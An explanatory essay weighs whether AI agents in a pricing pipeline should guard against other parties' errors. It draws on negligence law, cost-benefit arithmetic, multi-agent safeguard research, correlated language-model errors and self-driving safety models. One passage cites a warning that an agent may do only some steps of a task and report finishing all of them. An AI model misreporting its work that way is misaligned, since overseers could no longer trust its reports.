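In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge sank after a tug's crew tied its ropes badly, and the barge's owner wanted full payment. Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reduced the payment for the sinking because the owner had left nobody on board, and a man there would have called for help. Hand thought it reasonable to expect that amid the "haste and bustle" of a wartime harbour, other crews might not work carefully enough. Keeping a man on board would therefore have been a precaution against other people's foreseeable mistakes, limiting the damage without preventing the mistake.

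Hand explained that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

A storm raises the probability of an accident (P), and a crowded harbour raises both P and the severity of the loss (L), so either can justify a precaution that would be excessive on a quiet day. Hand also considered the burden on the bargee, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He required someone on board only during daylight working hours, and allowed absences even then if there was a good excuse.

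The formula in this simple form suits a precaution that removes the whole risk and never goes off by mistake. Few checks are like that. If a check catches only a fraction d of the errors, it prevents an expected loss of P × d × L. If it also wrongly stops a fraction f of good files, and each of those false alarms costs h, the false alarms belong in the burden along with the cost c of running the check. The check is then worth running when

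c + (1 − P) × f × h < P × d × L.

In the price-file example, the right-hand side is 0.005 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $20 per file. The left-hand side is $0.50 for running the check plus 0.995 × 0.02 × $50 for false alarms, for a total of about $1.50. The agent should run the check, which would save the company about $6,750 a year. Two-thirds of the burden comes from false alarms, so counting only the price of running the check would badly underestimate the burden.

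The check breaks even when about one file in 2,667 is bad, because it then prevents about $1.50 of expected loss per file and costs the same. The rate in the example is more than 13 times higher, so with everything else unchanged, the check would still be worth its cost if it caught only 6% of the bad files, if it wrongly held 39% of the good ones, or if a bad file cost $374 instead of $5,000.

On this approach, relying on others is sometimes right. If the pricing team began checking its own files and removed more than about 92.5% of the bad ones, the rate of bad files would fall below one in 2,667 and the publishing agent should stop checking. It should probably stop at an even lower removal rate, since the errors the pricing team misses may be ones a second check would also miss. Those who favour anticipation and those who favour the reliance rule can therefore agree in every pipeline where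 others are reliable, but they disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether others are reliable.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Hand did not think courts could usually do the arithmetic. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), two years after the barge case, he wrote that reliable figures for the probability were never available and that attempts to quantify the test were illusory. At best, they helped a judge see which factor mattered most in a particular case.

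Hindsight makes it harder to judge fairly how likely an error was. In *Latimer v. AEC* (1953), a man had slipped on a factory floor left oily by floodwater. Lord Porter noted in his speech (reproduced on judy.legal) that nobody else had slipped. The factory's safety engineer testified that the floor had been too dangerous to walk on, but the danger had apparently not occurred to him on the day. After a pricing error reaches customers, it will likewise seem obvious that someone should have expected it. The fair test is what the agent and the people who configured it could have known beforehand.

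Companies that run pipelines can keep better records than a harbour could in 1944. An agent can easily learn from its own records that a partner makes too many mistakes, but it can hardly ever learn that a partner makes few enough to justify skipping an easy check. Suppose the pricing team sent nightly files for a year without a single fault. The publishing team could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about one in 120. The check stops being worthwhile when the rate falls below one in 2,667, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 22 years of faultless files.

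Rare disasters are harder to account for. Suppose one bad file in 1,000 leads to a loss of $10 million, perhaps because bulk buyers order the whole warehouse at a hundredth of the price and a court makes the shop honour the orders. With one file a night, that would happen about once in 548 years, but it would add $50 to the expected loss per file, twice as much as all the ordinary errors together. If a person could catch every bad file by reading each one, at a cost of $40 per file, the ordinary errors alone would not justify the expense, because they cost only $25 per file. Including the disaster raises the expected loss to $75 per file, which makes the checking worthwhile. If the disaster is ten times rarer, the total falls to $30 and the checking is no longer worthwhile. No company could tell from its records which of those guesses is right.

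This matters mainly for expensive precautions, because an agent could justify almost any of them by imagining a bad enough outcome. The $1.50 check is worth doing either way. An agent can avoid relying on the guess by choosing a precaution that limits the loss directly. If the agent published the new prices to one shop first and to the rest an hour later, it would prevent most of the possible damage, however likely that damage was.

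An agent could also justify too many checks by counting the same loss many times. Prices can be in the wrong currency, a day old, missing a digit or copied from the wholesale list, and an agent could easily list 20 such errors. If it treated each as a one-in-200 risk of losing $5,000, then 20 separate checks, each as good as the first, would all seem to be worth $20. But one in 200 is the rate for all the errors together. If the 20 kinds are equally common, each occurs in one file in 4,000, and a check for that kind alone costs $1.50 but prevents only $1 of expected loss. The 20 checks would also hold about a third of the good files, and together they would cost more than the $25 per file that the company would lose with no checks.

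An agent might also make the opposite mistake of considering each kind of error separately and dismissing them all as too rare to bother with, even though a single comparison with last night's prices would catch most of them.

An agent can avoid both mistakes by asking what each further precaution adds to those already in place. About one in 1,000 files that pass the first check is still bad. A second check that caught 80% of these would prevent about $4.10 of expected loss per file, which is more than its $1.50 cost. A third would prevent only about $0.84, so the agent should stop at two. The second check is worth running only if it catches at least 29% of the bad files the first one missed, and it may well catch fewer if the same language model runs both checks with the same instructions.

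## The case for building safeguards into the system

People who favour system safeguards want the platform to check every price file, whichever agent sends it, and to take most other precautions against other parties' errors. They still expect each agent to do its own work carefully.

### What the safeguards look like

The owner of the price pipeline might start by barring the publishing agent from changing a price by more than 50% without a person's approval. That would stop a file that confused dollars with cents from going live, even if nobody had thought of that mistake. Code at the handoff could reject any file with missing products or an unexpected currency. In case every check missed an error, the platform, rather than the agent, could also keep the old prices ready to restore and release new ones to one shop first.

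*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of this sort, designed mainly to defend against attacks. Its operators write a charter for each agent, setting out its role, the message formats it accepts and what it may do. They also list which agents may message which. In one example, an agent that reads a database has no direct route to the service that sends email. When a message breaks a rule, the platform can block it, ask the user to confirm it, or let it through with a comment that gives the agent a chance to correct course. The designers prefer code to a language model's judgment wherever code can test a rule.

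A company can also introduce new agents gradually. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, each exposing the organisation to slightly more potential harm. A new pricing agent might run beside the old one for a month before any shop used its files.

### Why not leave it to the agent

An agent usually sees only its own part of the work. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, compares it to a bank teller who follows every procedure but still assists a fraud, because the teller sees only one of the many transactions involved. Banks therefore set limits and flag unusual patterns automatically.

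The same can happen with honest mistakes. In an invented case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. Each later agent does its job properly with the number it receives. A limit on how far an order may exceed the previous one would have stopped the mistake at the first purchase.

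In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) ask AI researchers to learn from how safety engineers deal with human error. Under what they call the person approach, an organisation traces an accident to an individual and retrains or disciplines them. Under the system approach, it assumes that people will keep making mistakes and changes their roles and equipment so that the mistakes do less damage. Most work on making AI agents safe follows the person approach, training the model as an organisation would retrain an employee.

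Bellay and colleagues argue that training alone is a weak guarantee, partly because a small change in a model's input can produce a large change in its behavior. They propose narrowing each agent's role, restricting its inputs and outputs to a simple language that other software can verify, and building reasonableness checks into its tools, while continuing to improve the agents themselves. Their paper reports no experiment.

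A rule in the platform also applies the same test to every file, whereas ten agents with different instructions may each use a different standard for a suspicious price. Before relying on the rule, an engineer can test it on 1,000 old files, including all the known bad ones. Anyone who wonders why the platform held a file can read the rule. It is much harder to find out what an agent will do when it is told to "watch for anything unusual".

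### The cheapest cost avoider

In some accidents, the injurer, the victim or a third party could have prevented the harm, and only one of them needed to act (Schäfer and Schönenberger 1998). The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the least cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". If the parties could bargain beforehand, they would arrange for that person to take the precaution. Strangers on a road cannot bargain, so the law should give that person a reason to act. Shavell's example of precautions costing 10 and 20 is a case of this kind.

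An AI agent cannot pay for a loss, but having it take a precaution may still be cheaper than leaving that to its developer or the pipeline's owner. The developer can reduce errors in every pipeline that uses the model by training it to read charts more accurately, but does not know what this shop charges for a kettle. The owner knows that prices rarely move by more than half overnight and can have someone write a rule that holds files with larger changes. Suppose the rule takes an engineer a day to write, at $600, costs almost nothing to run, rarely holds a good file and catches as many bad ones as the publishing agent's check. The agent's check costs the company about $1.50 per file, or $545 a year, so replacing it with the rule would pay for itself in about 13 months, or about three weeks if 20 similar pipelines shared the rule.

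The agent is the party that can most easily prevent the error when it depends on circumstances that no rule covers, such as a message from the pricing team that tonight's file is only a draft.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggested that when it is unclear who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily induce that party to act. Within one company, that is probably the pipeline's owner, who can rewrite the agent's instructions, narrow its permissions, switch to another model or ask the pricing team to check its own files. When a pipeline crosses two companies, nobody can do all of these things. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers liability for those who design, deploy and supervise agents, and cites an argument that developers and users should share it because neither has complete control.

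Uncertainty about who should act can also make everyone less careful. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) analyse accidents that either of two people could prevent, such as a diver landing on a swimmer. If a court will blame whichever of them could have avoided the collision more easily, and neither knows who that is, each takes less care than would be best, because care by either one protects both from blame. Fines work better in their model because a regulator can fine anyone who breaks a rule, whether or not an accident follows.

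Two teams that expect to argue later about who should have caught a bad file are in much the same position as the diver and the swimmer. A platform that rejects unchecked files works like the fine, because the team that skipped the check finds out immediately. However, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator, and a pipeline's owner may write a bad rule.

### An experiment on where reliability sits

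Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested how much reliability depends on the agents and how much on the system around them. They built a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. An inhabitant can attempt anything, but a central ledger checks each attempt against the actual state of the simulated world and either accepts it or rejects it with a reason. The researchers could change the agents without changing the ledger, or change the settlement's rules without changing the agents.

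Researchers disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, killed agents mid-task and restarted them, and in some runs replaced them all with a language model. The amount of work the agents completed varied enormously, but the ledger never accepted an invalid act or the same piece of work twice. All 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so they did not test the ledger's defence against false claims.

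The ledger refused more attempts when the researchers told the agents about a load of ore that did not exist. Over six week-long runs, agents that believed the story tried to act on it 5,455 times, and the ledger refused every attempt. An honest mistake had a similar effect in other runs, where an agent wrongly concluded that some delivered ore still needed hauling and tried to haul it an average of 828 times in a week.

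These refusals protected the settlement but did not save the agents any work. Agents made about 900 useless attempts in each run with the false story, but none when they were set to distrust its source. Similarly, a platform that rejects a bad price file keeps the shop from publishing wrong prices, but the shop has no new prices until somebody repairs the file, however often an agent resubmits it.

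Changing the system could also improve results without changing the agents. In another set of runs, saboteurs cut mine supports at night, and a tribunal with fixed rules decided who or what had caused each collapse. One version included a rule that recorded what each warning sign had shown before, so that a sudden change prompted a closer look. With this rule, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 out of 107 verdicts.

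The same tribunal also shows that system safeguards can fail in ways that are easy to miss. When the researchers removed at least half of those records, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102 verdicts. The tribunal still issued as many verdicts as before, and one indicator of its health even improved. The fault showed up in the number of sudden changes the rule detected, which fell from 35 to zero. Someone who runs a price check could watch for a similar drop, since a check that normally holds about seven good files a year may have broken if it stops holding any.

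Marsden and colleagues studied one invented world, designed its ledger to reject invalid actions, and gave the agents no reason to look for a way around it. The ledger also had a complete record of what was true. A pricing platform has no such record of what a kettle should cost, so its checks will miss some errors.

### When one check makes another unnecessary

Suppose the pricing team starts checking its files and catches 90% of the bad ones, and the platform later adds a check that catches 90% of the rest. The publishing agent's check still catches 80% of the bad files that reach it and still costs about $1.50 per file, including false alarms.

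| Checks already in place | Bad files that reach the agent | Expected loss per file | Loss the agent's check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| Pricing team's | 1 in 2,000 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Pricing team's and platform's | 1 in 20,000 | $0.25 | $0.20 |

The publishing agent's check is only just worth running after the pricing team's check. Once the platform has a check too, the agent would be spending $1.50 to prevent a $0.20 loss, so it should stop checking.

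The arithmetic is not a reason to drop the agent's check rather than the platform's. If the agent's check had come first, it would have left an expected loss of $0.50 per file, and the platform's check would have prevented only $0.45 of that, so whichever check comes second looks wasteful. Under Calabresi's test, the cheaper check should stay, and code that rarely holds up a good file is likely to be cheaper than an agent.

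The table also assumes that the checks miss files independently, so each catches its usual share of the bad files that earlier checks let through. But the files that get past the pricing team may be harder to catch. Without a platform check, the publishing agent's check would be worth running only if it caught at least 60% of them, and a check that catches 80% of ordinary bad files might fall short of that. If the platform's check missed exactly the same files as the pricing team's, it would prevent nothing, and the expected loss would stay at $2.50 per file, ten times the figure in the table.

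### Language models make the same mistakes

Checks that use language models are especially likely to miss the same files. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

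Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, the panel is worth

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it above about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

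People disagree about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, whereas a price is usually either right or wrong, but the pattern also appears where answers are more definite. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A company that switches to better models may therefore have fewer errors to catch, but a second model will not necessarily be better at catching those that remain.

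Forecasts show the same tendency. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

One reason may be that the same cases are hard for every model. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) describes a test that ran each of 20 prompts 100 times through eight classifiers. On any one prompt, the classifiers' answers varied almost independently, but across prompts the correlation between two classifiers reached 0.69. Repeating a model's check would then help little with a file that is hard for models in general.

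A more promising second check is one that works differently, such as a person, a comparison with suppliers' invoices, or ordinary code. Code can also be a better checker than a language model. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same decisions by a group of agents. Code caught 78.7% of the violations of the user's requirements, and a language model caught 59.0%. Three of the five kinds of run involved an attacker, so the figures are only a rough guide to honest errors.

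### What fixed checks let through

Code can enforce only the rules someone has written. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) describes a tool that applies fixed checks when one agent hands work to another. In a demonstration, a pricing agent gives a customer a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%. The file's format and arithmetic are correct, so a format check alone would pass it. The tool stops it because someone has entered the 10% limit. Elina, whose company makes the tool, acknowledges that a false statement will pass if it breaks no rule. A file of wholesale prices could therefore get through if every price stayed within the permitted range.

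Fixed checks can also stop good work. Elina tested the tool in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. The tool stopped the work 94 times, and 35 of those stops were false alarms. In eight of the false alarms, it mistook a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, for missing information. If each false alarm counts as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with the checks than without them. The first version of the paper counted many of these false alarms as successes.

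Elina replies that people can find such faults by inspecting and testing the rules, as happened here, and that new rules should only issue warnings before they are given the power to stop anything. The cost of each false alarm also matters more than the proportion of alarms that are false. In the price-file example, about five alarms in six are false, yet the check is worth running because a needless hold costs only $50. Stricter rules can still block many harmless requests. A gate that Chen and colleagues tried on recorded runs refused between 11% and 46% of them, depending on the model.

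No set of rules will cover every error, but agents can report the ones the rules miss. The publishing agent might notice that tonight's prices match a wholesale list it has seen before and warn the pipeline's owner, who can add a rule to catch the same error in every later file. The agent's judgment helps improve the safeguards, but the prices don't depend on that judgment every night.

That works only if the reports are accurate. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may do only the first and last steps of a five-step task and report that it did all five. The platform can keep its own log of the agent's actions, but the log won't include a suspicion the agent never had. The agent will notice the wholesale prices only if it opens the file and thinks about its contents, and the owner still has to decide how often that is worth paying for.

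## What driver training and self-driving cars show

The value of an agent's vigilance depends partly on whether anticipating other people's mistakes prevents harm. There is far more data on this from driving than from agent pipelines. Instructors have tried for decades to teach drivers to anticipate mistakes, and engineers have more recently had to program self-driving cars to do the same.

### Courses for people who can already drive

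Ker, Roberts and colleagues (2003) looked for every randomised trial of training for licensed drivers. Their review, *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, appeared in the Cochrane network's database of medical evidence. AstraZeneca, a drug company whose sales staff drove about 514 million kilometres in 2002, commissioned the review to find out whether the driving courses it gave them worked.

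The review by Ker and colleagues covers 24 trials published between 1962 and 2002, all but one of them American. Fifteen of the trials reported data on crashes. Drivers in the training groups were 0.98 times as likely to crash as the others, with a margin of error from 0.96 to 1.01, so the training prevented at most about 4% of crashes and may have prevented none. Traffic offences fell by about 4%, but they thought that biases in the trials might explain even that.

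A later review, *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, summarises earlier reviews, including one on retraining for drivers aged 55 and over. The retraining moderately improved their awareness and driving but did not reduce crashes. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, another later review, lists no reduction in crashes from school courses or from practice under a parent's supervision.

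These results are weaker evidence about defensive driving than they seem, because the trials tested courses rather than driving habits. Twenty of the 24 evaluated remedial programmes for people with bad driving records, and nine included training that was only a letter or a manual. In one trial, about half of the drivers due to attend group meetings never went. In another, 32% of the drivers who were meant to receive no training received it by mistake.

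Suppose that half of the drivers attend a course, a quarter of those change how they drive, and the new habits prevent a fifth of their crashes. Anyone would want habits that good. But across the whole training group, crashes would fall by only

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2.5%,

which is within the review's margin of error. The trials therefore can't distinguish useful habits that few people adopt from habits that don't help.

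A new trial may do better. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a plan to randomly assign 999 learner drivers in Pennsylvania to on-road lessons, online training in spotting hazards, or an online course unrelated to hazards. The researchers will follow them for six months after they get their licences.

The old trials are evidence against relying on instruction alone. Adding "watch for mistakes in other teams' files" to an agent's instructions is a little like mailing a manual to a driver. It might work, but the pipeline's owner would have to measure whether the agent then caught more bad files. Ker and colleagues advised AstraZeneca not to expect much from its courses and to cut unnecessary car journeys instead. Cutting journeys is closer to a system safeguard.

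### How a car decides what to expect

Self-driving software avoids one weakness of the courses, since a car keeps whatever following distance its code sets. Its designers still have to choose which of other drivers' mistakes it should allow for, because it cannot allow for all of them. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) write in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that never getting into that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

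Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, tried to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car should never cause a crash and should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, and it must take care where its view is limited. It should also treat the right of way as something that others give, and avoid any crash it can without causing another. The driver in *Salaam* who kept his speed as a car crept into his lane would have broken that last rule.

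The simplest part of the model concerns two cars in one lane. The car in front may brake suddenly. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may still be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap between them is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2m),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here

- v is the speed of the car behind, and w is the speed of the car in front;
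- ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond;
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- m is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the car in front covers.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour). The car behind takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10 metres at its original speed, another 0.25 metres because of the acceleration, and 55.1 metres while braking, about 65.4 metres in total. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², it stops in 50 metres, so the safe gap is 15.4 metres.

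The table also shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe gap.

| Hardest braking expected of the car in front | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,530 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Instant stop | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

The car behind is the same in every row. The assumption about the other driver determines how much road the precaution takes up. A more trusting assumption more than doubles the traffic the lane can carry, but weakens the guarantee. If the gap is based on the other driver braking at 4 m/s² and they brake at 8 m/s², it could be 25 metres too short.

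Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the instant-stop assumption because traffic could not flow normally under it. They want regulators to set the figures so that each driver or company does not have to decide how much to trust everyone else. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that within the model's limits, cars following one another under these rules do not collide. The proof does not cover a driver who brakes harder than the model assumes.

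The gap a car needs also depends on how hard it can brake. If the car behind could brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², it could allow for hard braking by the car in front with a gap of 22 metres instead of 40.4. A party that can recover quickly can therefore prepare for worse mistakes without giving up as much.

The model combines the reliance and anticipation rules. The car allows for the driver ahead braking as hard as the limit, even when that driver seems sensible, but relies on them not to brake harder. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the combination as an obligation not to drive aggressively and permission to drive assertively.

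### Who decides what is foreseeable

In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 2846. The standard sets out minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, for developers to use in their safety models. In a presentation, IEEE (2022) illustrates the idea with a pedestrian near the road. It asks whether a driver would expect the pedestrian to jump sideways into the traffic at any moment, or would judge from experience what pedestrians are likely to do.

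The standard does not cover a car's own errors in perceiving or predicting what others do, and IEEE (2022) warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car's software could use every required assumption about pedestrians and still fail to detect one.

According to an IEEE status report (2026), the group behind the standard published step-by-step guidance in April 2025, and in May 2026 it published an amendment that covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. Its eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators sometimes attend as observers. The companies know the subject well, but those that run self-driving cars also pay for any extra caution the standard's assumptions require.

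Regulators have compared self-driving systems with a good human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, entered into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). Where it gives no specific requirement, it refers to what "a competent and careful human driver" could do to minimise the risk, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site.

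An annex gives two mathematical models of this driver for three kinds of event: another car cuts in, the car in front brakes, or the car in front changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the models separate preventable events from unpreventable ones. If the model driver could have avoided the crash, the automated car should avoid it too.

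The regulation also sets minimum following distances, such as 26.7 metres at 60 kilometres per hour. With the figures from the earlier example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require 12.9 metres at that speed if the car in front might brake at 4 m/s², and 30.2 metres if it might brake at 8 m/s². The regulation's distance corresponds to the car in front braking at about 6.6 m/s². Anyone who sets a following distance therefore makes an assumption, at least implicitly, about how badly the driver in front might behave.

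A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour and added rules for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). In June 2026 the same UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a fuller copy of the story on Global Issues, these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must keep monitoring them on the road. When the story was published, the rules were expected to take effect about a month later.

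Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, tests its software against a more demanding standard, an imaginary driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo calls this driver "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON, and still uses the comparison when deciding whether new software is ready for the road. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such a driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

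### What Waymo's crashes show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 82% fewer. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

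| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Only one vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's 96% reduction in intersection crashes may come partly from anticipating other drivers' errors, since many of these crashes begin when somebody runs a light or fails to give way. But crashes involving only one vehicle fell just as much, and those seldom depend on another driver's mistake, so much of Waymo's advantage must come from making fewer mistakes of its own.

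An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) makes it easier to separate the two. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file about crashes of automated cars and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

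The most useful comparison involves two-car crashes in which one car runs into the back of the other. Each crash has one car that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers as a group hit and are hit equally often. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind twice, 91% below the human rate, while other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, 40% below it. Because there were so few crashes, the true rate of being hit could be anywhere from 65% below the human rate to 3% above it.

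Their data also allow a rough estimate for two-vehicle crashes of every type. Human drivers had 2.82 of these per million miles. If one driver is mainly responsible for each crash, the average driver is in about 1.41 per million miles that the other driver caused. Waymo's cars had 51 two-vehicle crashes, and Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten of its 64 crashes of all kinds. Other parties therefore caused between 41 and 51 of the two-vehicle crashes, or 0.82 to 1.02 per million miles, which is 28% to 42% below the 1.41 for human drivers.

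By that estimate, Waymo's cars avoid roughly a third of the two-vehicle crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused. However, Waymo's cars and the human drivers did not drive on quite the same streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

Even that third is not all due to defensive driving. Waymo's cars don't get drunk or tired. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president pointed out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Obeying the rules also helps, because a car that keeps to the speed limit has more time to stop for somebody who runs a red light, even if its software did not account for that possibility.

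Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator to study crashes that other drivers start. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. So a driver who did nothing to start a crash can often prevent it, at least in a simulator. But the software perceived well, reacted quickly and drove at lawful speeds in every run, so the result doesn't show how much of its success came from expecting the other driver's mistake.

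To find that out, researchers would have to run the same car with the same sensors and reactions and change only its assumptions about other drivers, which none of these comparisons did.

The figures have other limits. They leave out motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The company says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. About half of the cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The overall reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and Austin showed no improvement, though over a small number of miles.

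### When caution gets in the way

A cautious driver can also cause trouble. The obvious danger is a sudden stop, like Elizabeth Hemingway's in the Utah case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that overly defensive cars would confuse people and block traffic. Some people may learn to push in front of a car that always yields.

Waymo's record shows some signs of this. Its smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, and its cars were stationary just before impact in 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. ScienceBlog, reporting on data up to January 2025, described a slight increase in Waymo cars being struck from behind in Phoenix, though reductions in more serious crashes outweighed it. These counts don't show how many of the stops were needless, because a car waiting at a red light would also count as stationary.

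Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's share would be larger even if its cars braked normally, because they avoid most other kinds of injury crash, so it isn't strong evidence of erratic braking. The rate of front-to-rear injury crashes per mile is a better guide, and it is 48% lower than expected from human drivers. If excessive caution is causing rear-end crashes, other improvements have more than made up for them so far.

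Some of the harm could be missing from the figures. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If one of its cars stopped for no reason and the two cars behind it hit each other, the crash would not count. Waymo does this to match the police data, which treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is fair for comparing crash rates but poor for measuring how caution affects everybody else.

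A publishing agent's owner could easily make the same mistake. The agent's log would show a price file held for an hour and released without incident, but not that another team's agent had given up waiting and printed 500 leaflets with the old prices.

### From roads to pipelines

Software agents could use the method more easily than the numbers. The designers of a pipeline can write down the worst mistake an agent should be ready for and work out what being ready would require, as the safe-distance formula does for braking. The time an agent needs to notice and undo a mistake is much like a car's stopping distance. If wrong prices cost each of 20 shops $10 a minute, and the agent needs 25 minutes to notice them and restore the old ones, a bad file costs $5,000. Releasing the file to one shop first would limit the loss to $250 if the agent noticed before the other shops received it. Cutting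 the delay to five minutes would limit the loss to $1,000 even if every shop received the file at once.

Physics limits how hard the car in front can brake, an advantage that this calculation doesn't show. Even if that car could stop instantly, the car behind would need a gap of only 65.4 metres. A pricing error has no such limit and can be a factor of 100 or a million, so the people who run a pipeline may have to set one themselves, such as the 50% cap on unapproved price changes. The agent could then plan for errors within that range.

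Roads also have shared rules. Drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles both know what a red light means, and when one runs it, everybody can identify the mistake. An agent that receives a price file may have no written rule about who should have checked it. Lists such as IEEE 2846 are possible because pedestrians and drivers make similar mistakes almost everywhere, so a few scenarios cover a lot of driving. But one pipeline may confuse dollars with cents while another drops every product whose name contains an accent. Each owner would have to compile a list from their own pipeline's records, and a new pipeline has none.

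Agents have some options that drivers lack. They can sometimes ask the other party what it intends, which a driver can't do when the car in front might brake. For example, a publishing agent can ask the pricing team whether it meant to sell kettles for $3,000, as long as nobody downstream needs the file immediately.

Testing is also easier. A company can run the same agent twice on the same 1,000 old files, with instructions to trust them the first time and to expect common errors the second, and count the bad files it catches and the good ones it holds in each run. Only the assumption about the pricing team would differ between the runs.

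## Whether checking stops errors from spreading between AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how errors spread through pipelines of language models. Their studies often merge three questions: whether one agent's error reaches the end of the pipeline, whether a check would catch it first, and whether the agent doing the work should do the checking. For example, even if errors spread easily, a simple program might stop most of them, and the working agent would then add little by checking too.

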